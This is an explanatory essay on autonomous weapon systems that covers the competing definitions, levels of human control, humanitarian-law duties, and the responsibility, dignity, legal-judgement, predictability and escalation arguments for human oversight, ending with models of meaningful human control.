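# Human oversight of autonomous weapons and the role of stakeholder values in making the rules

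## Autonomous weapons, human oversight and the people affected

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A person still decides to launch it, but nobody approves the individual strikes, and that person may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Human oversight means keeping such a weapon within bounds by limiting it beforehand, supervising it while it runs, and reviewing afterwards what it did. Governments have debated how much oversight is enough since 2014, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, took up the subject in Geneva. They have not reached agreement, and in November 2026, A News reported, they gave their experts another two years and left open whether the eventual rules would be legally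 binding.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Autonomy in this sense depends on which steps of an attack the machine performs alone. The steps are identifying something as a possible target, selecting it for attack, and engaging it, which means using force against it. CCW states discuss lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally defines such a weapon as a system that can do all three "without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still meets this definition even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand or its users employ it only to damage objects.

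The United States has used a similar test since 2012. Its directive on autonomy in weapons, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), covers any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation most closely tied to the laws of war, adopted much the same test in 2016. The British defence ministry's 2018 definition was much stricter. It required a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which no existing machine can do in the relevant sense.

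Definitions of autonomous weapons differ on whether they include the Harpy, a loitering munition made by the Israeli company IAI. A loitering munition is a flying bomb that waits in the air for something to attack. *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Enemark's written evidence to a British parliamentary committee, describes how the Harpy surveys a large area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then crashes into the source and explodes. It needs no link to an operator, though it cannot fly beyond a set time or outside a set area. The American, ICRC and Geneva definitions include the Harpy. The British one excludes it because homing on a radar signal requires no grasp of a commander's intent. China's 2018 definition also excludes it. To meet that definition, a weapon must, among other things, be impossible to stop once it has started, kill regardless of conditions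 and targets, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. France declared in 2016 that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist, so by its account nothing in service could qualify.

Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, collected twelve official definitions, including these, and found that the narrow ones weaken promises that rely on them. If the term refers only to machines that nobody can build, a government can pledge never to acquire autonomous weapons without giving anything up. The British campaign group Article 36 made that complaint about Britain's own assurances. A broad definition has the drawback of including weapons that armed forces already use, though the ICRC considers this an advantage because existing weapons give rule-makers real cases to examine. Because a definition only establishes what the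 rules are about, a state can accept a broad one and still argue that most of the weapons it covers should remain lawful.

Small differences in wording can also change which weapons a definition covers. The Geneva draft joins the three functions with "and", while Taddeo and Blanchard's own proposal uses "or". Read literally, their proposal would cover a weapon that identified targets by itself but left the firing to a soldier. They also object that only the French and Chinese definitions mention learning, since a weapon that goes on learning in the field may no longer behave as it did when it passed its tests. The Geneva draft addresses learning in a rule instead of in the definition. Under that rule, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change the parameters of its own mission without human intervention.

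### Drones and targeting software

A remotely piloted armed drone is not an autonomous weapon, though public debate often lumps the two together. Software may handle the drone's take-off, landing and navigation, but a distant crew chooses the target and fires. Enemark sees no serious ethical concern in automating those flying tasks. Autonomy in this sense does not require artificial intelligence, since a sensor and a fixed rule can be enough to trigger an attack. Many weapons also contain AI that has no part in choosing what to strike, so the presence of AI does not make a weapon autonomous.

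Decision-support systems, which recommend targets or actions to a person who then decides, are harder to distinguish from autonomous weapons. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents to give commanders information faster. Its chief AI officer promised that human judgement would be "at the center of every targeting decision", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The formal distinction is clear because a person approves the strike, but its value depends on whether that person does more than accept the software's recommendation. *Defining Autonomy*, published by the think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The proposal has some merit where the software does nearly all the work, but it would also obscure the legally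 useful fact that, with decision support, a person always approves the strike.

### Where the human stands

People can have three roles in an attack. With a "human in the loop", a person approves each attack. The American directive classes such weapons as semi-autonomous, including "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves to a target that a person picked. With a "human on the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets on its own while an operator watches and can stop it. The 2012 version of the directive counted these weapons as autonomous despite this supervision. With a "human out of the loop", people set limits in advance and the weapon operates within them. The phrase is slightly misleading because the limits may be strict. The Geneva draft mentions restrictions on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, along with some means of timely deactivation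 or self-destruction.

In practice, a weapon can shift from one level of human control to another. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks spotted by reconnaissance aircraft twenty minutes earlier. A human selected that formation, so the weapon looks semi-autonomous. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is doubtful that the original human choice still covers what they do, and Tan finds that the American definitions do not settle the question.

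Official language can obscure how much control people have over autonomous weapons. American targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it, describes current practice as "human in the loop" but foresees systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them instead of approving them. Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But American policy does not prohibit weapons that work without one, as the Congressional Research Service points out. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the US government interprets as involvement in how, when, where and why a weapon is used, not necessarily manual control. The policy therefore does not guarantee that a soldier approves every shot, as "in the loop" might suggest.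 Many critics prefer to ask for "meaningful human control", which means enough control for people to remain morally and legally responsible, but they disagree about how much that is.

### What the law already requires

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons as to any other. Three of its duties come up constantly. Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians or civilian objects such as homes and schools. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution means taking every feasible step to spare civilians, including checking the target, choosing the weapon and the moment with care, and calling off the attack if the facts change. The states in Geneva have provisionally agreed that these obligations fall on states,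 parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines.

The human position determines when somebody has to make these judgements. An operator who approves each strike can weigh the scene at that moment, but one who only sets limits has to judge in advance, from a forecast of who and what will be there, and that forecast can be wrong. The Harpy, for example, seeks only radars, and a military radar is a lawful target. But Enemark notes that the weapon does not appear to be designed to deactivate itself if people unexpectedly come close to the radar after launch. He treats this as a failure to discriminate, though proportionality and precaution seem at least as directly relevant, since both depend on who is near the target when the weapon arrives. For the same reason, the Geneva draft would prohibit the use of any autonomous weapon whose effects in attack the user cannot anticipate and limit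 as the law requires.

### Responsibility, accountability, values and norms

This section distinguishes responsibility from accountability. A person is responsible for an outcome when it followed from choices they made with some understanding of the consequences and some power to act differently. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For example, an officer may be accountable to a court martial, or a defence ministry to a parliament. An inquiry that cannot get answers, or whose findings have no consequences, falls short of accountability in this sense.

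Someone can be held accountable for an error without being fairly to blame for it. Suppose an army always punishes the operator on duty when an autonomous weapon hits the wrong people, even if that operator could neither understand what the weapon was doing nor intervene. There is an actor, a forum and a penalty, but Enemark calls such a person a "predesignated scapegoat", and nobody addresses the real source of the error. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command. That statement identifies the actors, but whether blaming them would be fair depends on what they could know and do. In Tan's example of the scattered tanks, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would have to answer for an unlawful strike.

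A value is something that a person or group considers important, such as safety, dignity or accountability. A norm is a rule that states what a value requires in a given setting. For example, the provision in the Geneva draft that would confine autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects is a norm that serves the value of civilian safety. The same value can support opposite norms. The US government argued in a 2018 white paper that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians, and it does not support a ban. The roughly 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations that the Congressional Research Service counts as favouring a ban are also worried about civilians, but they doubt that the weapons can respect the principles of distinction and proportionality. Part of this disagreement is about facts, and better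 evidence on how the weapons perform could narrow it. People who believe that no machine should ever decide to kill a person would still object, however accurate the weapons became.

### Who has a stake

A stakeholder is anyone who uses, makes or regulates an autonomous weapon, or who may be harmed by it. Commanders and soldiers could gain a weapon that reacts faster than they can and still works when the enemy cuts communications. They could also be blamed for its mistakes, and some of them could be hit by it. When President Trump ordered a quick revision of the American directive in June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon in a published letter how it would protect its own service members, allied forces and civilians in host nations if the revision weakened testing or human judgement.

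Civilians in conflict zones have the most to lose from autonomous weapons. They also have a great deal to gain if the optimistic claims about accuracy are right, but they cannot verify those claims and have little say in whether the weapons are bought or deployed. Governments seek military advantage and fear that rivals will get it first; American officials have stated that competitors could compel the United States to develop such weapons. Governments must also weigh the danger that cheap versions will spread. Before the November conference, the UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could get hold of autonomous weapons that target people. Governments are unusual among the stakeholders because they buy the weapons, write the rules for them and run many of the forums that would judge their misuse.

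Developers gain contracts and influence over what is technically possible, and risk their reputations if a product kills the wrong people. They also know things that the other groups do not. The Government Accountability Office, a watchdog for the US Congress, surveyed ten officials helping to build AI weapons and tools for the Pentagon. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations, as KJZZ reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said the requirements for their projects were not aligned with the department's own tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment. Ten officials are a small sample of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, so the survey is weak evidence about the Pentagon as a whole. The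 answers do suggest that some of the people doing the work have doubts about oversight.

Humanitarian and campaign groups have a stake in the rules and in their own access to the meetings where states write them, though they have no weapons to gain or lose. The ICRC warns that users will struggle to predict and limit what autonomous weapons do. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. It complained that the November conference excluded civil society from many discussions. Such groups often speak for civilians in war zones, few of whom chose them as representatives.

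This raises three questions. Why insist on human oversight if a machine might one day make fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier? Whose values should decide how much oversight the rules require, when the people who would fire these weapons, build them and live where they are used want different things? And how could those values get into rules that governments, the weapons' main buyers, will write?

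## Arguments for requiring human oversight, and the objections to them

Soldiers kill the wrong people out of fear, anger, exhaustion and revenge, which machines do not feel. In 2009 the American roboticist Ronald Arkin based the best-known case for autonomous weapons on this difference. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire where a soldier would shoot first. Arkin argued that armed forces may use robots if this would lead to fewer deaths than using soldiers. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, goes further, arguing that there are strong moral reasons to use any such weapon that reliably obeys the laws of war, partly because fewer soldiers and drone pilots would then suffer psychological harm or carry guilt for mistakes.

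Defenders of human oversight answer Arkin in two ways. Some agree that wrongful deaths are what matters but doubt that machines would cause fewer of them. Others argue that even if machines did cause fewer, a killing can be wrong because nobody is held accountable for it or because no person decided on it.

### Whether machines would kill fewer people unlawfully

In *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) propose a test based on the risk that an army will unjustly kill a given civilian on the other side. Using autonomous weapons is permissible only if that risk is lower than it would be with an all-human army and as low as the technology allows.

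They do not judge policies by the number of deaths alone, because a policy with fewer deaths can still be unjust. In an example they borrow from the philosopher James Lenman, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so about 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, reducing expected deaths to 20. Another reduces them to 11, but one million people could fairly complain because it raises their risk to 1 in 100,000, five times what it was before.

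Civilians facing an army of robots seem to have grounds for complaint, since the robots spare the attacking country's soldiers but expose foreign civilians to a danger they never accepted. Simpson and Müller answer that the right comparison is with a war fought by soldiers, not with peace. A dam above a village may burst, but the villagers are better off if the dam is less likely to drown them than the undammed river was. Similarly, civilians gain if robots put them at less risk than soldiers would, even though the attacking soldiers gain more.

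Whether r2 is below r1 is a factual question, and Simpson and Müller found only weak evidence on it. Scientists mostly gave their best estimates or asserted an answer without support. Arkin expected machines to do better, while the computer scientist Noel Sharkey expected them to do worse. Trials that tested soldiers and machines on the same scenes, with the same people judging the results, would be more informative. The scenes would have to include wounded and surrendering fighters, civilians carrying guns, and an opponent trying hard to fool the sensors, because a machine designed for typical targets is most likely to fail in these cases. Investigators would then need to check the results against records of real attacks.

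The choice of human for the comparison matters as much as the choice of scene. If the realistic alternative to an autonomous weapon is an operator watching the same camera feed from safety, the weapon should be compared with that operator rather than with a frightened soldier in a street. Some of the benefits Arkin credits to autonomy come from taking the soldier out of danger, which a remotely piloted drone also does. Enemark raises a related worry that if human conduct in war got worse, a machine's conduct could get worse too and still count as an improvement on humans. The requirement to keep r2 as low as possible partly deals with this, provided somebody enforces it.

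Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, told a Red Cross conference that autonomous weapons could comply with the law better than humans do, but she saw little investment in the controls that would make this happen. The easiest step would be stricter legal reviews of new weapons. It would be harder and more expensive to build digital models of the civilian surroundings, update them in real time, and design interfaces through which commanders can understand them. Conroy also observed that some of the most shocking AI-enabled harm to civilians in current wars was arguably planned meticulously by humans in the loop, whose software did exactly what they asked. This counts against assuming that a human presence makes an attack lawful. It also means Arkin's case depends on how armies choose to build and use the weapons, and so far it supports testing them more than it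 supports removing their supervisors.

### Who answers for a wrongful killing

Even a weapon with an excellent record will sometimes kill someone it should not, which raises the question of who is responsible. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that people who make or run a learning machine can no longer predict what it will do, so it is unfair to hold them responsible for its behaviour. In his view, society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

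Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, built an argument against autonomous weapons on the same problem:

1. In a just war, somebody must be fairly answerable for each killing.
2. When a highly autonomous weapon kills, its programmers are not fairly answerable, and neither is the commander who sent it or the machine.
3. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow defends the opening premise, that someone must be responsible for deaths in war, as the least that people owe an enemy. He argues that killing without anyone taking responsibility treats the dead like vermin, and that relatives are entitled to know who killed their family member and why. Responsibility also matters in practice because courts cannot prosecute a war crime without a culprit. The premise rules out weapons that typically leave nobody to blame for the deaths they cause, though an occasional accident that is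 nobody's fault does not breach it.

To support the premise about blame, he imagines an aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. It has made no error, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The programmers could not control what the aircraft learned, and if they warned the buyer that it might attack the wrong targets, they were not negligent. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, much as a gunner accepts that some shells go astray, but the commander does not control which targets a truly autonomous weapon chooses. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer. A robot capable of suffering in the relevant way would be a moral person, and nothing would be gained by sending it to die instead of a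 soldier.

Sparrow compares such a weapon to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape a commander's control but too immature to take the blame. Simpson and Müller reply that Joseph Kony and his adult lieutenants were clearly responsible for killings by the children whom his Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed in central Africa. It is negligent to give a weapon to someone who is not competent to use it. By the same reasoning, the officers and politicians who field a half-competent machine must answer for what it does. Commanders also have more control than Sparrow allows, because they can usually decide whether to launch the weapon even if they cannot steer each strike. This reply works only for commanders who have a real choice and enough information to make it.

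Some failures will remain that nobody could reasonably have prevented. Simpson and Müller compare these to the collapse of a bridge. Every bridge has a tolerance level, which specifies how reliable it must be and under what conditions. If it falls because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. If it falls because someone drove a seven-ton lorry over a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is to blame. But if rain of a kind expected once in 300 years sweeps it away, perhaps nobody is to blame. For weapons, governments would set the required reliability, engineers would build to it, and commanders would keep to the permitted conditions of use. Each would be to blame for failing in that task. Simpson and Müller suggest that it could still be permissible to deploy robots that attacked one civilian for every hundred combatants, with no one to blame for the civilian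 deaths.

That leaves Sparrow partly right, since a smaller gap remains. Even where no one is to blame for a death, though, a state could owe the bereaved family an explanation and a payment. Simpson and Müller similarly allow that a drug company may owe compensation for a side effect even if it was right to sell the drug.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. Because that person consents, this is less unfair than punishing Enemark's predesignated scapegoat, but it also leaves the fault in the weapon uncorrected. A more recent reply, *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque. Software that records what information it used and which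 options it rejected could give investigators better evidence against a commander than anyone's memory. That is true if people outside the chain of command can obtain and interpret the records. Even then, a log of what the software processed does not show that the commander understood the weapon when launching it.

The responsibility argument therefore does not rule out all autonomous weapons, and Sparrow did not claim that it did. He thought the autonomous weapons that existed when he wrote, which had little independence, raised no ethical questions beyond those raised by other long-range weapons. The argument does support requiring identifiable people who know enough about the weapon, and have enough power to restrict it or refuse to use it, to be blamed fairly.

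### Whether a machine may decide to kill a person

Many opponents would object that a machine must not decide to kill a human being, even if the weapons were reliable and a commander answered for each one. The UN Secretary-General has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", and an ICRC expert said that those aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

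The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that people have a duty not to let a machine initiate lethal force unless a human has determined in each case that the force is morally and legally legitimate. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised similar concerns at the Human Rights Council in 2013. The argument assumes that respect for a person's dignity requires whoever kills that person to have considered whether the death is justified. It holds that a machine matches sensor readings to a profile without understanding what a death means, so when it selects and kills someone, nobody has considered whether that death is justified.

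Much the same seems true of weapons that hardly anyone calls undignified. A cruise missile understands nothing, and a gun crew shelling a trench never considers the individual soldiers in it. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow argued that weapons differ in the attitudes they convey, and that autonomous ones fail to convey respect for enemy combatants, or even convey disrespect. Jenkins and Purves replied, in a paper also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), that this distinction is illusory. Sparrow himself had admitted that the theoretical foundations for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves were weaker than critics sometimes claimed, but he thought they were strong enough to justify a ban.

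Firing on a trench differs from launching an autonomous weapon in what a person has decided, not in what the weapon understands. The gun crew, or the officer who gave the order, has concluded that the people in that trench are lawful targets now. Someone who launches a weapon to search a district for armed people has reached no conclusion about any particular person, and may not know that the people it eventually hits exist.

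Anti-personnel mines lack such a decision too, but Sparrow had already condemned them for it in 2007, so the comparison with mines weakens the dignity argument less than the comparison with missiles does. In his rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), Sparrow mentions mines that defend a fixed installation, on marked ground fenced off from civilians. He raises them as a difficulty for anyone who condemns a weapon solely for failing to tell civilians from soldiers. They are also a difficulty for the dignity argument, which implies that a soldier who climbs the fence and steps on a mine suffers a wrong that he would not suffer if a sentry shot him. Some people will accept that, but it is a demanding claim to base a treaty on. Amanda Sharkey, who reviewed the debate in 2019, doubted that opponents of autonomous weapons should rely heavily on dignity, a word with several competing meanings.

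A related argument is that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, even when it does the right thing. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make this argument, and also hold that moral reasoning cannot be reduced to a set of rules. Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, rejects both this argument and Sparrow's, and finds nothing wrong with autonomous weapons in principle. Enemark's version is easier to apply to a battlefield. He points out that soldiers sometimes show mercy to an enemy whom the rules allow them to kill, and doubts that AI could ever do so.

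*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021), an earlier work by Conroy under another surname, retells an example from the American writer and former soldier Paul Scharre. A little girl herding goats in Afghanistan circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The team did not shoot her, but a weapon programmed to attack lawful targets might have. The story suggests that what is lawful and what is right can differ in ways that nobody foresees when writing the rules. It does not prove that a person must approve every strike, because programmers could add a rule against attacking children. Soldiers also depart from the rules out of cruelty, and a fair comparison with autonomous weapons has to count those cases as well as acts of restraint like this one.

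### Legal judgement before the target is known

An argument from existing law avoids the dispute about dignity. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) starts from the premise that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution depend on context and that humans have to apply them. Users of an autonomous weapon have to rely on a forecast of what it will do, so before activating it they must satisfy themselves that every strike it could make would be lawful, anywhere in its area of operation and for as long as it stays active. The ICRC concludes that they can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

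Such a forecast is feasible for some targets. Warships, tanks and military radars are military objectives by nature, and will almost certainly still be military objectives an hour later. Other objects are lawful targets only because of their current use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops temporarily and then returns to ordinary service. A weapon sent to destroy the bus might strike it when it is full of civilians. The status of people is even harder to forecast, because a fighter who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight gains protection at once, and a civilian who joins the fighting loses protection only while taking part.

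Proportionality would remain difficult to judge even with better cameras. Enemark criticises advocates who treat it as moral arithmetic, because a human life and a military objective have no common unit of measurement. Even the simpler task of distinction depends on context. Software may detect the shape of a rifle without being able to determine who is carrying it or why.

Human commanders have no formula for proportionality either, and reasonable ones disagree. If a machine's assessments regularly fell within the range that competent commanders would accept, it is not obvious why an attack should be unlawful just because no human judged its proportionality. The best answer is that a commander can explain the decision and a court can question the explanation. But this returns to the argument about responsibility, and a commander could also explain why it was reasonable to trust the machine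 in those conditions.

Devitt describes a case that favours more autonomy. A missile is on its way to a building when a child walks in. Preventing the harm seems just, even if only the missile's software can act in time. This is a good reason to let machines call off attacks but not start them, because designers can require a person to approve the target and allow the software only to abort. Devitt also considers a weapon that calculates, faster than any human could, which corner of a building to strike to reduce the harm. That gives the machine more discretion, but a person has still chosen the building.

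Existing law therefore supports requiring human judgement before every launch, and again whenever the facts are likely to change before the strike. Machines that could reliably recognise surrender would reduce the need for the later decision, but they would help less in judging how much harm to civilians a military gain can justify.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

A commander's forecast is of little use if the weapon does not behave as expected. The law prohibits weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit. The ICRC reasons that if nobody can understand, predict or explain what a weapon will do, nobody can direct it properly, and using it is "tantamount to blind firing". It is especially worried about weapons that continue learning after activation and about complex swarms, in which many machines interact to produce behaviour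 that no one programmed. In armed conflict, an enemy may make a weapon even less predictable by hacking it, feeding it false signals or disguising potential targets.

The 2026 reply on responsibility agrees that insufficient predictability is the real ethical problem. But it isn't obvious how much predictability is enough. Conroy notes that the answer is likely to depend on who is judging and on the military objective. Doctors prescribe medicines without knowing which patients will have side effects. Simpson and Müller discuss Mefloquine, an antimalarial drug that makes some people hallucinate. The rate of hallucinations among all patients, rather than any one patient's reaction, shows whether the drug meets its required standard. Regulators could similarly license weapons based on a long test record, even if engineers could not explain every output.

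Test results are less reassuring when there is an enemy, because they hold for conditions like those of the test and an opponent will look for different ones. If thousands of weapons run the same software, one trick may fool them all, whereas soldiers tend to make different mistakes. Knowing why a weapon selects its targets helps its users work out when it will fail, which is a sound practical reason to want explanations as well as good results. These concerns call for realistic testing, limits on where and how long the weapon operates, and a means of stopping it, but they do not require a person to approve each strike. The case for the tightest limits weakens as the weapons become more reliable.

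### Escalation between states

Simpson and Müller's test compares the dangers of one war fought in two ways, but does not account for how many wars there will be. Enemark points out that autonomous weapons might reduce unjust harm in each incident and still do more harm overall, if attack and defence became too fast for humans to understand and conflicts escalated more quickly. As a hypothetical example, if the weapons halved the unjust deaths per conflict but tripled the number of conflicts, total unjust deaths would rise by half.

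One side's weapon could mistake a patrol for an attack and fire. The other side's weapons would respond automatically, and the exchange could be well under way before an officer on either side learned that it began with an error. Sparrow explains why states might accept this danger. The time available for a decision in combat keeps shrinking, and an enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its operator. Once one country can deploy weapons that work without oversight, every other country has a powerful incentive to do the same.

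The danger is plausible, but evidence for it is harder to find. Enemark himself cautions that claims about future outcomes are difficult to substantiate, and there is a plausible argument on the other side. Because losing a drone kills no crew, a government may feel less pressure to retaliate than it would after losing a crewed aircraft. For the same reason, though, it may take more risks with the drone in the first place.

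If Sparrow is right about the incentives, a country that alone insists on human control puts its forces at a disadvantage. The escalation argument is therefore a better reason for mutual limits than for unilateral restraint. Simpson and Müller cite the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines as proof that states can agree to give up a useful weapon. The precedent is encouraging, although the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty. Mutual limits would matter most when firing could start or widen a war, and a person should make that decision. The limits would not need to cover every shot.

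### What the arguments require of two weapons

A close-in weapon system is a rapid-firing gun that shoots down missiles in the last seconds before they hit a ship. If a sailor had to approve every shot, the missile might hit before the gun could fire. Conroy cites the system as an autonomous weapon that is highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour. The ICRC notes that armed forces have used such systems for years with a human who can suspend or cancel an attack.

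Few of the arguments support requiring that approval. The captain can know what the gun does and decides when to switch it on, so someone can be held responsible. The dignity argument hardly applies, because the gun selects missiles, not people, though it could fire at a crewed aircraft by mistake. An incoming missile is a military objective by nature, but somebody still has to consider nearby air traffic and where the debris will fall. The gun is also unlikely to start a war, except through the same kind of mistake, because it fires only at objects about to hit the ship. Supervision, a narrowly defined target and a working off switch meet most of these concerns.

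Suppose a small loitering munition circles over a town for two hours and attacks anyone carrying a rifle. The commander who launches it could fairly be held responsible for foreseeable mistakes, such as an attack on a farmer or a police officer, so the responsibility argument alone might not rule out the weapon. A shorter flight over a smaller area would reduce those mistakes, but it would not help the weapon recognize when an armed man is trying to surrender. Asaro argues that dignity requires a human decision about each person attacked. A munition that waits for that decision is no longer autonomous, so his requirement amounts to a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The operator must also properly check each target before approving an attack. Sparrow observed that a fighter pilot who relies on a computer to mark aircraft as friend or foe makes the final decision but may not fairly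 be blamed if the marking is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that problem worse.

The ICRC's working paper of August 2026 draws a similar line between the two weapons. It asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people, and to restrict the others to targets that are military objectives by nature. An ICRC advocacy paper (2026) says the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the Geneva talks, also calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* made nearly the same distinction ten years earlier. It concluded that using autonomous weapons against infantry or insurgents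 in cities was unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future, but that the usual criticisms did not rule out constrained uses against particular targets.

The ICRC's detailed reasons for the prohibition are mostly practical. The organisation finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful killing, including of people trying to surrender. Police forces might adopt them, although human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The ICRC also shares the UN human rights office's concern that armed groups and criminals could acquire them. A machine that reliably recognised surrender would weaken the first objection, but it would not stop the weapons from spreading and would make them more attractive to police. The ICRC's ethical objection, which it treats separately from its legal analysis,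 would remain whatever the machine could do.

Only the dignity argument, or one close to it, therefore supports permanently requiring a person to approve every attack on a human being, however well the weapon performs. The other arguments support human roles that can change with the weapon, its target and its surroundings.

| Argument | Human role it requires | Ship's missile defence | Munition that hunts people | If machines improve |
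|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Someone with enough knowledge and power to be fairly answerable | Captain and designers can answer for its use | Commander can answer for foreseeable errors, less fairly for learned behaviour | Still applies; harder to meet if the weapon becomes more independent |
| Dignity | A human decision about each person attacked | Little objection, since the targets are missiles | Approval of each attack, which amounts to a ban on the autonomous version | Does not weaken |
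| Legal judgement | Judgement before launch, and again if the facts may change | Limits set in advance, with attention to air traffic and debris | A fresh decision close to the strike, because people's status changes quickly | Weakens for recognising targets, less for proportionality |
| Unpredictable effects | Testing, operating limits and a means of stopping the weapon | Feasible for a narrow and well-tested task | Very tight limits, or no use where civilians are present | Weakens, unless enemies find new ways to fool it |
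| Escalation | A human decision before force that could start or widen a war | Supervision, especially near foreign aircraft | Depends on where it flies; strictest across a border | May grow stronger if combat speeds up |

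## Models of what makes human control sufficient

"Meaningful human control" began as a campaign phrase. In *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a doctoral thesis that the Dutch army supported, Verdiesen (2024) credits the British group Article 36 with moving it to the centre of the debate through reports and policy papers from 2013 onwards. Almost anyone can endorse the phrase, but an inspector could not use it alone to judge whether a particular crew has enough control over a particular weapon. Scholars have since tried to turn it into conditions that somebody could check. The early conditions mainly concerned the operator. Later ones also covered the machine's behaviour and the institutions around it, which makes them more complete but may also make them easier for a government to satisfy on paper.

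### What the operator needs

In 2015 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote a primer on the subject for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. They named three components of meaningful human control:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
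3. Sound design, testing and training allow them to control the weapon's use effectively.

An inspector could check most of this from test reports, training records and what the operator's screen showed. The crew of a ship's missile-defence gun would probably pass. The second component is harder to apply to a munition that circles over a town searching for people with rifles. Its operator knows what kind of target it will attack but not which people will match the description, and the wording leaves unclear whether knowing the kind is enough.

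In 2020, Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum objected that these components suit any weapon, autonomous or not. That is a minor fault at most, because a standard that already makes sense for artillery is a reasonable minimum. Their stronger objection is that the components describe one person handling one device, whereas a strike usually also depends on planners, intelligence staff and manufacturers whom the operator may never meet.

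Many definitions add a power to intervene. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) summarises four features that Merel Ekelhof and Amanda Eklund found common to existing definitions. Operators need training and clear information. They need a means of changing or stopping the attack, and enough time to use it. The weapon has to be predictable and well tested, and a system of accountability has to cover it from first concept to retirement. The power to intervene is probably the strictest of these, since it can rule out a weapon that satisfies the rest. A Harpy flying without a link to its operator would not meet this requirement, even if the crew understood the weapon well at launch.

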